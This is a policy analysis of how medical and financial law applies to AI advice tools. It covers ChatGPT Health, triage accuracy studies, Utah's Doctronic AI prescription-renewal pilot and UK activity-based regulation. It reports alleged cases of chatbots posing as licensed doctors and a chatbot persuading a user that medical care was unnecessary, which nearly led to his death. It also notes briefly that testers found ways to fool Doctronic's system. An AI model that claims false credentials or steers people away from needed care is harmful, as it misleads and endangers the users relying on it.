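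OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, the day after the FDA published both revisions. Users can connect their medical records and apps such as Apple Health, and ChatGPT uses these in its answers. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) states that the product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". It also says that over 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week, and that more than 260 doctors helped shape its responses, including "how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician".

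Under the regulation on intended use, OpenAI's disclaimer counts in its favour but doesn't by itself determine the product's intended use. OpenAI worked with doctors to make the model better at judging how urgently someone should see a doctor, which is triage, and that design is evidence against the company. So is its knowledge that people ask about their health on a very large scale.

OpenAI can argue that sending a person to a doctor is the opposite of diagnosing her. This argument holds if ChatGPT tells the woman to call an ambulance, but it fails if ChatGPT tells her that she probably has heartburn, because that is a diagnosis and gives her a reason to stay at home. A better argument is that the FDA already leaves similar software alone.

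That reply would not cover everything ChatGPT Health can do, because users can also upload photos and files. If the woman uploads a heart trace from her watch and asks whether her rhythm is normal, answering would require a kind of analysis that the FDA has long regulated and that is not on its list of unpoliced software. A single message could move her conversation from a function the FDA tolerates to one it polices. The FDA does not appear to have acted against OpenAI over either function.

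European law has no equivalent of the American exemption for software that advises doctors. In the European Union, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually needs a check by an outside body before its maker can sell it, and the requirements rise with the harm a mistake could cause. The maker's stated purpose still matters, as it does in Britain. In 2023 Britain's medicines and devices regulator said that a general-purpose language model was unlikely to be a medical device if its developer made no medical claims for it, but that a model adapted for or directed at medical purposes probably would be. On that view, ChatGPT Health is much more likely than ordinary ChatGPT to count as a medical device. OpenAI left Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area out of the launch without giving a reason, though people there could still ask ordinary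 ChatGPT the same question.

### Who can practise medicine

State law makes it an offence to practise medicine without a licence. California's law covers anyone who diagnoses, treats or prescribes for another person's illness, or who advertises doing so. Unlike the federal definition of an investment adviser, it doesn't require payment, so whether a ChatGPT user pays matters less here.

Publishing a medical encyclopaedia that lists the symptoms of a heart attack isn't practising medicine, because the book describes the disease in the same way to every reader. But ChatGPT's answer to the woman is about her own symptoms. If someone with no medical training ran a telephone line telling callers whether their chest pain was serious, a California prosecutor would have a good case against him.

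Software cannot hold a medical licence. California's attorney general said in a January 2025 advisory, quoted by the law firm Alston & Bird (2026), that only humans can be licensed to practise medicine in the state. California also bans corporations from practising it. OpenAI therefore couldn't get a licence for ChatGPT, whereas in finance a company can apply for authorisation in its own name. OpenAI could put licensed doctors in charge of the answers, which would be slow and expensive, or try to keep ChatGPT from doing anything that counts as practising medicine. Utah allows an AI system to renew prescriptions, a rare exception to the rule that a human professional must make such decisions.

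It is unsettled whether a company practises medicine when its software diagnoses someone. A patient's lawyer would say that the company designed the product, offered it to the public and is responsible for what the product does, as it would be for what an employee does. The company would say that it published a tool, that no one on its staff knew the patient existed, and that she was free to ignore the answer. It could also raise the free-speech objections to licensing that apply to investment advice.

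### Two state laws on health chatbots

California and Illinois have passed more specific laws. Since January 2026, California has banned AI products from using titles or phrases that imply a licensed human is providing their health advice. A chatbot may not call itself a doctor or put "MD" after its name, and the state's licensing boards can act against a company whose chatbot does. The ban corrects one dangerous misunderstanding with little burden, but it doesn't affect the quality of the advice, so a chatbot that describes itself as software may still tell the woman to take an antacid.

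Illinois went further in August 2025, but its law covers only therapy, not advice about physical symptoms such as chest pain. Only licensed professionals may provide therapy there, and they may not leave therapeutic decisions or conversations with clients to AI, though they may use it for paperwork and some other support. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 for each violation. The law exempts self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy, so makers of general-purpose chatbots will say that their products offer only general support.

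### The lawsuits of 2026

In the clearest licensing case, Pennsylvania asked a state court on 5 May to stop Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot site Character.AI, from letting a chatbot present itself as a licensed doctor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026). This was the state's first lawsuit against a chatbot's owner over medical content. The law firm Alston & Bird sees the case as a sign that states are more willing to enforce their licensing laws against AI services.

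Character.AI displays notices in its chats that its characters are not real people and that users should treat what they write as fiction. These notices are a more reasonable defence for an obviously fictional character than for one that claims to hold a medical licence, because that claim encourages users to disregard them. Pennsylvania's case is easier to make than a state's case over ChatGPT's triage would be, because Pennsylvania doesn't need to show that any of the advice was wrong.

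The plaintiff in Tech Justice Law Project's *Winters Complaint* (2026), a private suit against OpenAI, accuses the company of practising medicine without authorisation. He had uploaded medical records, including X-rays and laboratory results. He alleges that the model GPT-4o diagnosed him with dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate, and wrote him a personal recovery plan. He also says it convinced him that seeking medical care was unnecessary and might kill him.

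EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers* describes what appears to be the same suit. It reports that the user nearly died of a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. ChatGPT at first told him to see a doctor, but he alleges that it stopped giving this advice in later conversations and told him during a dizzy spell that he would recover with time. If so, a disclaimer at the start would have given him little protection when he needed it.

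These are allegations, and OpenAI may dispute what the chatbot wrote and whether it caused the delay in his care. The plaintiff also claims negligence, which doesn't require him to prove that OpenAI practised medicine. He would have to show that the company was careless and that he would have gone to a doctor sooner without ChatGPT.

On 1 June, Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI on different grounds, alleging that the company misled the public by aggressively marketing ChatGPT as safe while it gave users dangerous medical advice and caused other harms (EPIC, *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Later that month a coalition of attorneys general was investigating the company, and a spokesperson said OpenAI took their concerns seriously and was cooperating (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026).

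A claim about misleading marketing, like the FTC's against DoNotPay, does not require deciding whether software can practise a profession. If Florida wins, OpenAI may have to describe ChatGPT more cautiously, but the chatbot could keep giving the same advice.

### What happens when people use a chatbot for triage

A model that can give the right answer may still fail to help the person who asks. Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested this in a randomised study of 1,298 British adults. Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Each participant imagined being the patient, chose a level of care and named conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers gave some participants one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) and told the rest to use whatever they would normally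 use at home, such as a search engine.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using one of the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People without an assigned model chose the right level of care about as often as people with one, and were better at naming conditions. Some people with a model left out important details, and some didn't pick the right suggestion out of several. Two users described much the same symptoms of a brain haemorrhage, but the model told one to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

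The participants were not ill, and someone with real chest pain might describe it more carefully or less carefully than they did. The models date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones. A better model would improve the results in the first row of the table more than those in the second, unless it was also better at getting people to tell it the facts.

Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested ChatGPT Health soon after its launch. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes how Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 60 scenarios and had three doctors decide how urgent each was. The researchers then ran each scenario 16 times, for a total of 960 interactions, changing details such as the patient's race or sex, or whether someone played down the symptoms.

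According to *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, a summary by the American Academy of Family Physicians, ChatGPT Health's advice was not urgent enough in 51.6 percent of the emergencies and too urgent in 64.8 percent of the cases that needed only care at home. It did better on the cases in between. It recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes, but in one asthma case it identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation and still advised the patient to wait. Its suicide alerts appeared less reliable when a user described how he planned to harm himself than when the risk was lower.

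The 960 interactions are variations on 60 scenarios, only some of which were emergencies, so they provide less evidence than 960 separate scenarios would. If ChatGPT Health got one emergency wrong in every variation, that would add 16 failures. The 51.6 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often it would fail across all the emergencies that real people describe.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) also criticises how the researchers asked the questions. They made the chatbot pick one of four lettered answers and restricted the knowledge it could use, so it could not look things up as it normally would. In a partial repeat of the test, more natural conversations raised accuracy by 6.4 percentage points, and in some cases the forced choice of a letter caused many of the failures. Diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication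 of diabetes, was given the right level of urgency in every trial. But after a second, closer repeat, the paper rejected the simple conclusion that natural conversation fixes the problem. Its main point is that a test's format can change the results, so anyone relying on a failure rate needs to know how the researchers asked the questions.

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) gave each chatbot all the facts in a single message. Together, the chatbots underrated 23 emergencies, and they reported high confidence every time. If about a quarter of the roughly 1,700 trials were emergencies, that is a failure rate of between 5 and 6 percent, far lower than in the ChatGPT Health test. But the two tests used different patients, and real users rarely supply every relevant fact at once.

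*Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (November 2026) compared two versions of a triage tool for patients, one in which a language model decided how urgent the case was and one that used a statistical model and more structured questions. Neither was better in every way. Clinicians rated both versions well for talking to patients and summarising cases, and lowest for asking enough questions, finding the diagnosis and recommending the right care. A patient would notice that the tool communicated well but would have no way to notice that it had left out a question.

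### Compared with staying at home or calling a nurse

Whether a chatbot does harm overall depends on what people would have done without it, which a failure rate doesn't show. Suppose 50 people with chest pain are having an emergency, the chatbot wrongly tells 25 of them to wait, and everyone follows its advice. If 35 of the 50 would otherwise have stayed at home, the chatbot has sent ten more people to hospital in time, but if only 15 would have stayed at home, it has sent ten fewer. The Oxford study is the most useful of these experiments for regulators because it had a comparison group, although its participants made hypothetical choices.

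The traditional alternative to a chatbot at one in the morning is a telephone line. Many American health insurers offer members free calls with a nurse. In England, anyone can call NHS 111, where most callers first speak to a trained adviser who is not a clinician and reads questions from a screen. Nurses and paramedics can take over if necessary. So software already does much of the triage on some telephone lines, but a person asks the questions and can hear that a caller is short of breath.

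Telephone triage also misses emergencies. A 2011 review by Linda Huibers and colleagues found that out-of-hours telephone triage was safe for 97 percent of all patients and 89 percent of urgent ones. But when researchers had actors call with high-risk symptoms, the advice was safe only 46 percent of the time. Difficult invented cases can therefore make a service look much worse than it is with ordinary patients. The 46 percent figure is close to ChatGPT Health's result in emergencies, but the two are based on different cases and definitions of a mistake, so they don't show that the chatbot is as good as a nurse. A fair comparison would have the same actors consult both the chatbot and the telephone line.

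The telephone services have one clear advantage in that they can learn about their mistakes. An insurer or a public health service can check whether a caller who was told to wait ended up in hospital the next day. OpenAI has the conversation but usually won't find out what happened to the woman with chest pain. Makers of regulated devices must report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused. The FDA could apply that duty to health chatbots while still leaving the other device rules unenforced. Its decision not to police symptom checkers is based on the assumption that the risk is low, and these reports would help to test that.

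## Utah's permission for an AI system to renew prescriptions

In January 2026 Utah let an AI system renew prescriptions for patients who have run out of refills, a job that state law reserves for licensed clinicians. Doctronic, the health technology company that owns the system, had asked the state to relax the rules for it, and the state published the terms. The makers of general-purpose chatbots, by contrast, argue that licensing rules don't cover their products.

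Suppose a 61-year-old man in rural Utah takes lisinopril for high blood pressure. He has no refills left, and his doctor's next free appointment is five weeks away. He could go without the drug, look for another doctor, or use Doctronic's AI system to renew his prescription.

### What the state agreed to

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024, inside the state's Department of Commerce. The office can offer a company a regulatory mitigation agreement, which relaxes named rules for one product for a limited time. An agreement needs the consent of the agency that regulates the industry, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. For Doctronic, that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses Utah's doctors. Earlier agreements covered a mental health app for teenagers and a tool that helps diagnose dental conditions,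 according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. All three parties signed it in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. The division promises not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice when the AI renews a prescription, as long as the company follows the agreed procedure, but the agreement doesn't give the AI a licence. The division also promises not to discipline a Doctronic doctor solely for being the named prescriber on a renewal without ever dealing with the patient.

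Other laws still apply. Patients keep their right to sue, the agreement doesn't relax the rules for Doctronic's other services, and the company must obtain any federal permission itself. The agreement runs for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more, and the state can end it at any time for any reason. The agreement works much like the SEC staff's safe harbour for crypto software, except that it covers only one company and requires it to send data to the state every month.

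### How a renewal works

The steps below come from the agreement, apart from some details of the website and the fee, which come from Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026).

1. The patient confirms that he is in Utah, enters the drug he wants and chooses a pharmacy in the state.
2. He uploads his ID and a selfie, and pays $4.
3. He photographs his pill bottle or an old label. The system reads the drug and dose, and checks that the name matches his ID.
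4. The system looks for his latest prescription in Surescripts, a national network of pharmacy records. If it finds a newer one with a different dose, a doctor takes over.
5. The AI asks why he takes the drug, whether it is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
6. If his answers fit clinical guidelines, the system sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. If they don't, it refers him to a doctor.

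The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist can see that an AI system issued the renewal and can refer it to a doctor. The AI may not start a new drug or change a dose, and after a limited number of renewals the patient has to see a clinician.

The agreement lists 192 drugs. Many treat chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, but the list also includes contraceptives, vitamins and ibuprofen. It leaves out controlled substances, such as strong painkillers.

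Doctors check the AI's work less closely as the pilot grows:

| Phase | Patients | What a doctor reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone else | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month |

From phase 2 onwards, a patient may have taken the wrong drug before a doctor sees the mistake. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, but not what results it must achieve. The state was stricter with Legion Health, which it later allowed to renew some psychiatric drugs. Legion's AI must agree with the reviewing doctors more than 98 percent of the time in the first phase and more than 99 percent in the second, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

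Doctronic's monthly reports give the number of renewals the AI accepted and refused, how often doctors agreed with it, users' complaints, and any harm to patients the company learns of. If the man with high blood pressure fainted and went to hospital, Doctronic might never hear about it.

Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy that covers the AI, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. Yet its terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped any claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was more. A patient who renewed one drug every month would pay $24 in six months, so his cap would have been $200. The state's AI office noticed these terms after launch and, in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of 6 May, proposed that Doctronic delete the malpractice disclaimer and lift the cap for renewals.

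### The evidence before launch

Doctronic's proposal to the state relied on a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth consultations, whose authors included the company's two founders. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the treating clinician's in 81 percent of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2 percent. Experts who reviewed cases where the diagnoses differed thought the AI had done better in 36.1 percent of them. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that these results impressed the Department of Commerce.

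The 99.2 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks. In at least 18 percent of cases, or about 90 patients, the AI and the clinician agreed on the treatment but disagreed on the most likely diagnosis. Many minor illnesses call for the same treatment, which made a matching plan an easy test to pass. Agreement also doesn't show that either was right, since the study did not establish what happened to the patients afterwards.

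The task in the study was also different from renewing prescriptions. Urgent care deals with new complaints, whereas a renewal depends on whether a drug the patient has taken for years still suits them. Deciding that may require a blood test or blood pressure reading that the patient doesn't have.

Five hundred cases are also too few to rule out rare harm. If one case in 1,000 led to a serious mistake, a sample of 500 would have a 61 percent chance of containing none. Even with the 1,250 patients in the pilot's first two phases, at one renewal each, there would be a 29 percent chance of seeing no serious mistakes.

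### The first five months

The state published early results in May, which Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* describe. Scaled to 1,000 requests, they come to roughly this:

| The AI's decision | Reviewing doctor agreed | Reviewing doctor did not |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | 655 | 65 (wanted more information) |
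| Refer to a doctor (280) | 193 | 87 (thought the AI too cautious) |

A second doctor then reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned. In total, 97 percent of the AI's recommended renewals were approved by at least one doctor. This measure is generous because it counts a renewal as approved even if one doctor objected. Both this figure and the first doctors' 91 percent are below the 98 percent that Utah requires of Legion, although the state may calculate Legion's rate differently.

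The doctors worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the man taking lisinopril had forgotten to mention dizzy spells, the doctor would have seen no problem and agreed with the AI. The agreement rate could therefore be high even if the AI asked the wrong questions. The first phase was also small, with only 250 patients planned. The state has since begun an independent evaluation.

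About three months after launch, the AI office had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to its web page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. When the AI and a doctor disagreed, the reported risk to the patient was minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers found weaknesses that someone could exploit to fool the system deliberately, but the office thought typical users were unlikely to come to harm. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. The safety record is reassuring about the pilot as it then ran, with a doctor approving every renewal, but it is much weaker evidence of how the AI would perform alone.

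The pilot was still in its first phase seven months after launch. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check 10 percent of cases in the second phase, although the agreement requires a doctor to review all of them. The office can approve such a change in writing, but checking fewer cases would produce much less of the evidence the second phase was meant to provide.

### Objections from doctors and pharmacists

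The Utah Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot only after it had started. In a letter on 20 April, 11 of the board's 14 members asked for the pilot to be suspended immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They argued that each refill is a clinical decision and that patients who renew without a proper assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

The next day, the state refused the request for an immediate suspension. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the board's role was advisory. The doctor's review was quite a good reason not to suspend the program immediately, but doctors will stop reviewing every renewal in the second phase, and the board was worried about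 what the AI would do without them.

John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without appropriate oversight by doctors put patients at risk. Pharmacists objected that Doctronic's AI, unlike a pharmacist, can't measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants to renew a lisinopril prescription (Drug Topics, 2026). The AI could ask the patient for a reading, but the patient may not own a monitor.

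The AI office replied in its May memorandum that ordinary renewals are often no more careful. Doctors' offices approve many requests in batches with little individual review, and telehealth doctors renew drugs for people they have never met. A Utah pharmacist can already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without a doctor's approval. The office also cited an estimate that 22.1 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider. Without Doctronic, these adults may run out of medicine.

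This is a good argument for getting the man through the five weeks until his appointment, but a less convincing one for managing his blood pressure this way for a year. The office conceded that pharmacists have information the AI lacks, and that up-to-date records matter most for chronic disease, which the pilot treats. But it decided against requiring access to health records. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free telehealth visit, and note the reasons if they decline.

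The office tightened its position on some drugs. It proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and one drug has since come off the list, according to a later state presentation. For several drugs that prevent blood clots, it proposed questions about bleeding before each refill, a first supply of only 30 days, up-to-date laboratory results and a visit to a doctor at around day 90. In the same memorandum, the office defends the list by saying that it already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, which is hard to reconcile with the proposal to require laboratory results.

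Members of the medical and pharmacy boards had publicly raised concerns about these drugs. That they succeeded in getting changes suggests the state should have consulted them before launch, as the medical board said. The office has since set up a joint working group with the medical board. The office also wants help with about 40 proposals for new pilots, according to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the board.

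### Federal law and the AI-prescriber bill

Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones. In ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, raised two federal questions about a newer Utah pilot: whether the software is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission, and whether only a licensed human may prescribe.

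Federal law requires a prescription from a practitioner "licensed by law" to administer the drug. Doctronic could argue that the doctor named on each renewal meets this requirement. That argument is sound while she reviews each request first. Once the AI works alone, the argument would depend on treating her as the prescriber even though she knew nothing about the renewal.

The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). This protects Doctronic for now but doesn't settle what the law means.

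The Healthy Technology Act, which Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced in January 2025, would let an AI system qualify as a practitioner that can prescribe drugs if both the state and the FDA permit it. The bill would remove the doubt about whether software can prescribe, but Doctronic would need permission from the FDA, which has so far not intervened. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

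### From renewals to first prescriptions

Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, thought most of the drugs on Doctronic's list were low-risk, but she warned early on about "scope creep", in which approval of one modest use of AI quickly leads to much wider use. Utah has since moved about as fast as she predicted. It has also put her on an advisory group for its health pilots.

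By October 2026 the state had approved three more pilots. One, from Nolla Health, lets an AI system issue first prescriptions, which Doctronic's agreement forbids. It covers only creams and other topical treatments for adults whose acne isn't severe, and the AI must choose from treatments approved in advance. A doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI prescribes by itself and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. A first prescription for an acne cream is probably safer than a three-month renewal of a blood thinner, so the legal distinction between first prescriptions and renewals is a poor guide to risk.

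The other two pilots, for prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy, had not begun when ASCO AI in Oncology reported on them. Two of Utah's main health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also signed on to the state's experiment, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

No other state appears to have given an AI system similar permission. Doctronic has held talks with Arizona and Wyoming. Those two states, along with Texas and Delaware, can relax rules for new products in much the same way as Utah.

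The first 12 months of Doctronic's agreement ended on 24 October 2026. The state does not appear to have announced whether it granted the one extension the agreement allows. Even with that extension, the relief would end by October 2027, and Doctronic would then probably need the legislature to change the law.

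## Proposals to regulate the activity instead of the type of firm

Utah deals with AI prescribing by making exceptions for one company at a time. A more general approach is to impose the same duties on everyone who performs an activity, whether a bank, a software company or an individual. Supporters sum this up as "same activity, same risk, same regulation".

### The case for the principle

A saver who loses £20,000 on an unsuitable investment loses the same amount whether a bank's adviser or a chatbot recommended it. If only the bank has to check suitability and pay compensation, the chatbot's maker has a cost advantage unrelated to the quality of its product. Giving both the same duties removes that advantage. It also means lawmakers don't have to write new rules whenever a new kind of company enters the market.

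In *Regulating fintech*, a speech to members of the European Parliament, Restoy (2021) said the slogan came from the financial industry. Fernando Restoy was then chairman of the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. Banks liked the slogan because they feared that large technology companies would compete with them under lighter rules. Regulators liked it because it promised to reduce regulatory arbitrage. Central Banking's *Global big tech regulation needed, says BIS paper* reports that a later BIS working paper called activity-based regulation of these companies a good starting point.

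### Risks that come from combining activities

Restoy's main objection was that two firms can perform the same activity and create different risks. For example, two hypothetical lenders might each have £100 million of loans. The first uses only its shareholders' money, while the second uses £6 million from shareholders and £94 million from depositors, who can withdraw it at any time. If each loses £8 million on its loans, the first lender's shareholders bear the whole loss. The second lender's shareholders lose all their money, and the firm is £2 million short of what it owes depositors, who have good reason to rush to withdraw. A rule about lending alone would treat the two firms identically. The danger in the second comes from combining lending with deposits, so it needs rules that apply to the whole firm.

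Restoy concluded that the choice between entity-based and activity-based rules should depend on their purpose. He wanted entity-based rules for financial stability and, in some cases, for competition. He saw no reason to treat providers of the same service differently in rules on consumer protection and money laundering. He opposed a general move to activity-based regulation, and his longer paper, *Fintech regulation* (2021), argued for more entity-based rules for large technology companies.

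Borio and colleagues, also at the BIS, think the slogan is too vague to be useful. "Same risk" could refer to the failure of a firm, of one activity or of several activities at once, and each needs a different rule. They also reject the idea that activity-based rules must treat competitors equally. If one company handles most of a country's payments, an outage there does far more damage than one at a small rival, so a payments rule meant to protect the financial system should be stricter for the big company.

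One proposal for large technology companies would start with activity-based rules and add rules for the whole group. A company might have to put its financial business in a separate subsidiary, so that regulators could supervise it without imposing financial rules on, say, a search engine. Under this proposal, governments would probably also need to limit how such companies use data from one service in another.

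Restoy's division makes sense for AI. Activity-based rules work well for consumer protection problems, such as a chatbot recommending a bad investment. But one AI company may supply the same model to many banks, and a rule for each bank's lending would not address the risk this creates. If an update made the model slightly more likely to reject self-employed borrowers, each bank might see only a small fall in approvals, while self-employed people across the country would find it harder to borrow. Mills warns that regulators have little information about how many firms depend on the same models.

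Restoy also thought in 2021 that consumer protection needed little change, because technology companies offering financial services already held licences to do so and were therefore bound by the usual rules. That assumption no longer holds, as the makers of general-purpose chatbots generally argue that they need no licence.

### Why Britain's activity test leaves gaps

Britain already defines its regulatory perimeter by activity, so a general call for activity-based regulation doesn't specify what should change. Yet Mills found that companies outside the perimeter were gaining influence over people's financial decisions. A service can fall outside the perimeter because it isn't a regulated activity, because nobody provides it by way of business, or because it is unclear who provides it.

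| What happens | Is the activity listed? | By way of business? | Who provides it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose chatbot recommends a named fund | Probably | Unsettled | The company that runs the chatbot |
| A chatbot chooses which savings accounts a user sees first | Probably not | Yes, if the company sells the placement | The company that runs the chatbot |
| A paid app's agent picks a fund and buys it for a customer | Yes | Yes | Probably the app company, but the model's maker and the broker are also involved |
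| A saver runs a free agent on her own computer | Probably not, since she is managing her own money | No | The saver herself |

The definition of advice works better than its critics suggest, because it covers recommendations from both people and chatbots. The business test is the main obstacle to applying the definition to general-purpose chatbots. The FCA could explain how it interprets the test without waiting for a new law, although a court could disagree with that interpretation.

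The definitions fail more clearly in the second row. Mills expects the companies that control AI interfaces to influence which products people see and how those products rank. If a chatbot lists a savings account paying 3.8 percent above one paying 4.5 percent because the first bank paid for the position, a saver with £10,000 could earn £70 less interest a year. The investment advice rules don't cover ordinary savings accounts, so clarifying the business test wouldn't help her. General consumer law might, if the chatbot misled her.

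Identifying the provider becomes a bigger problem as agents take over more of the work. The FCA has warned that technology providers may need authorisation, but that warning leaves open which company needs it when three companies each supply part of an agent.

### How the Designated Activities Regime works

The UK Parliament created the Designated Activities Regime, which allows an activity to be regulated without requiring everyone who performs it to get a licence. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *introduction to a parallel universe*, the amendments that established the regime took effect in August 2023, but it is being phased in as the regulations for each activity come into force. Its main purpose was to help replace financial rules inherited from the European Union, some of which applied to people the FCA doesn't authorise. The Treasury can also use it for new activities.

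The rules are in *Designated activities*, Part 5A of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. A new designation would work as follows:

1. The Treasury drafts regulations that describe the activity. It must have a connection to British financial markets, or to financial products that people in Britain buy or sell.
2. Both Houses of Parliament approve the draft. In an urgent case the Treasury can make the regulations first, but they lapse after 28 days, not counting long recesses, unless both Houses approve them.
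3. The regulations either ban the activity or set conditions for it. They also state which matters the FCA may make rules about, and whether it may give orders to particular companies.
4. The FCA writes its rules.
5. Anyone who carries on the activity must follow the regulations and the rules, but needs no authorisation unless the same work is also a regulated activity.

The FCA's *Designated activities regime* explains that the FCA's rules under the regime apply only to the designated activity. If the Treasury designated one thing that a chatbot does, the FCA would gain no power over the chatbot's other activities. The FCA thinks the regime suits activities that need some regulation but for which requiring authorisation would be disproportionate.

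The statute does not generally require an activity to be carried on "by way of business". The Treasury can describe an activity by how it is done or who does it, and can apply the restrictions to people outside Britain. It could therefore regulate investment recommendations by AI systems whether or not the maker is in the business of giving advice. That would settle the argument over general-purpose chatbots for the designated activity, but would leave open what "by way of business" means elsewhere.

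Customers might still get no compensation. They can't sue for breach of statutory duty when a firm breaks a rule under the regime, unless the Treasury's regulations create that right. By default, a breach also doesn't cancel a transaction or count as a crime. A&O Shearman's *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Designated Activities) (Supervision and Enforcement) Regulations* (2025) describes regulations made in January 2025 that let the FCA investigate companies, criticise them publicly and fine them, but a fine doesn't repay the saver who lost £20,000. If the government used the regime for AI without providing for compensation, it would preserve one of the biggest differences between a licensed adviser and a chatbot.

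So far the Treasury has mostly used the regime for more traditional parts of finance, such as short selling (betting that a share's price will fall) and securitisation. It has also used the regime for part of the new cryptoasset rules, which suggests it is willing to apply it to new technology. The regime couldn't cover medical triage, because it is limited to finance.

### The other powers Mills proposed

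The FCA can now only recommend a designation. Mills suggests that in the longer term it should ask for direct powers under the regime, though his review doesn't specify them. Letting the FCA designate activities itself would avoid delays like the one over buy-now-pay-later lending. But deciding which businesses to regulate is partly a political choice, and ministers and Parliament answer to voters for it. A reasonable compromise would let the FCA designate an activity for a year, with the rules lapsing unless Parliament approved them.

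Mills also suggests that the FCA ask the government to strengthen the powers over critical third parties, which are suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. The Treasury designates each of these companies individually, so this is entity-based regulation of the kind Restoy wanted. In January 2026 a committee of MPs recommended that the Treasury include major AI providers, according to *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Freshfields. Mills notes that the existing powers cover only systemic problems. They would suit an AI company whose outage could stop several banks from serving customers, but they wouldn't help a saver who got bad advice, since her loss doesn't threaten the financial system.

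Mills's third proposal is to give the FCA and other sector regulators direct powers under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act. The Act lets the Competition and Markets Authority decide for itself that a company has broken consumer law, and fine it up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover. With those powers, the FCA could act against a chatbot company that misled savers, without first proving that the company needed a financial licence. The FTC's case against DoNotPay had a similar advantage. Both approaches are limited, however, because a chatbot can give bad advice without its maker misleading anyone.

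The FCA is unlikely to get any of these powers soon. FCA chair Ashley Alder welcomed the review but praised the regulator's existing approach, and officials have since said they won't press for legislation on AI.

### Drafting a rule for agents that move money

Suppose the Treasury decided to designate the activity of moving a consumer's money with an AI agent. A first draft might read:

1. The activity is operating an AI agent that sends an order to pay, invest or borrow from a consumer's account, when the agent chose the recipient, amount or timing and the consumer did not confirm that order.
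2. The operator is whoever controls the agent's connection to the account.
3. It makes no difference whether the operator charges a fee or acts as a business.
4. People who run an agent only on their own money are exempt.
5. Operators abroad must comply if the consumer is in the United Kingdom.

The FCA's rules could then be short. They might require the operator to get a spending limit from the customer, let her cancel at any time, record every order and report losses to the FCA. Mills suggests similar minimum conditions for agents, including valid instructions from the customer and permission that she can revoke. The Treasury's regulations would also have to entitle her to a refund if the agent exceeded its instructions.

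Apart from the risk of avoidance, the definition is too broad. It would cover the many banking apps that round purchases up to the nearest pound and save the difference, because the software chooses the amount. A fixed formula of this kind is hardly an AI agent, and new rules for it would achieve little. The draft would need to exclude formulas that the customer has chosen and could check herself.

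The designation would also overlap with existing law. A company that starts payments from customers' bank accounts generally needs permission under Britain's payment rules, and one that buys investments for customers may need authorisation. The designation would not replace those requirements, so it would mainly be useful for agents that neither requirement covers.

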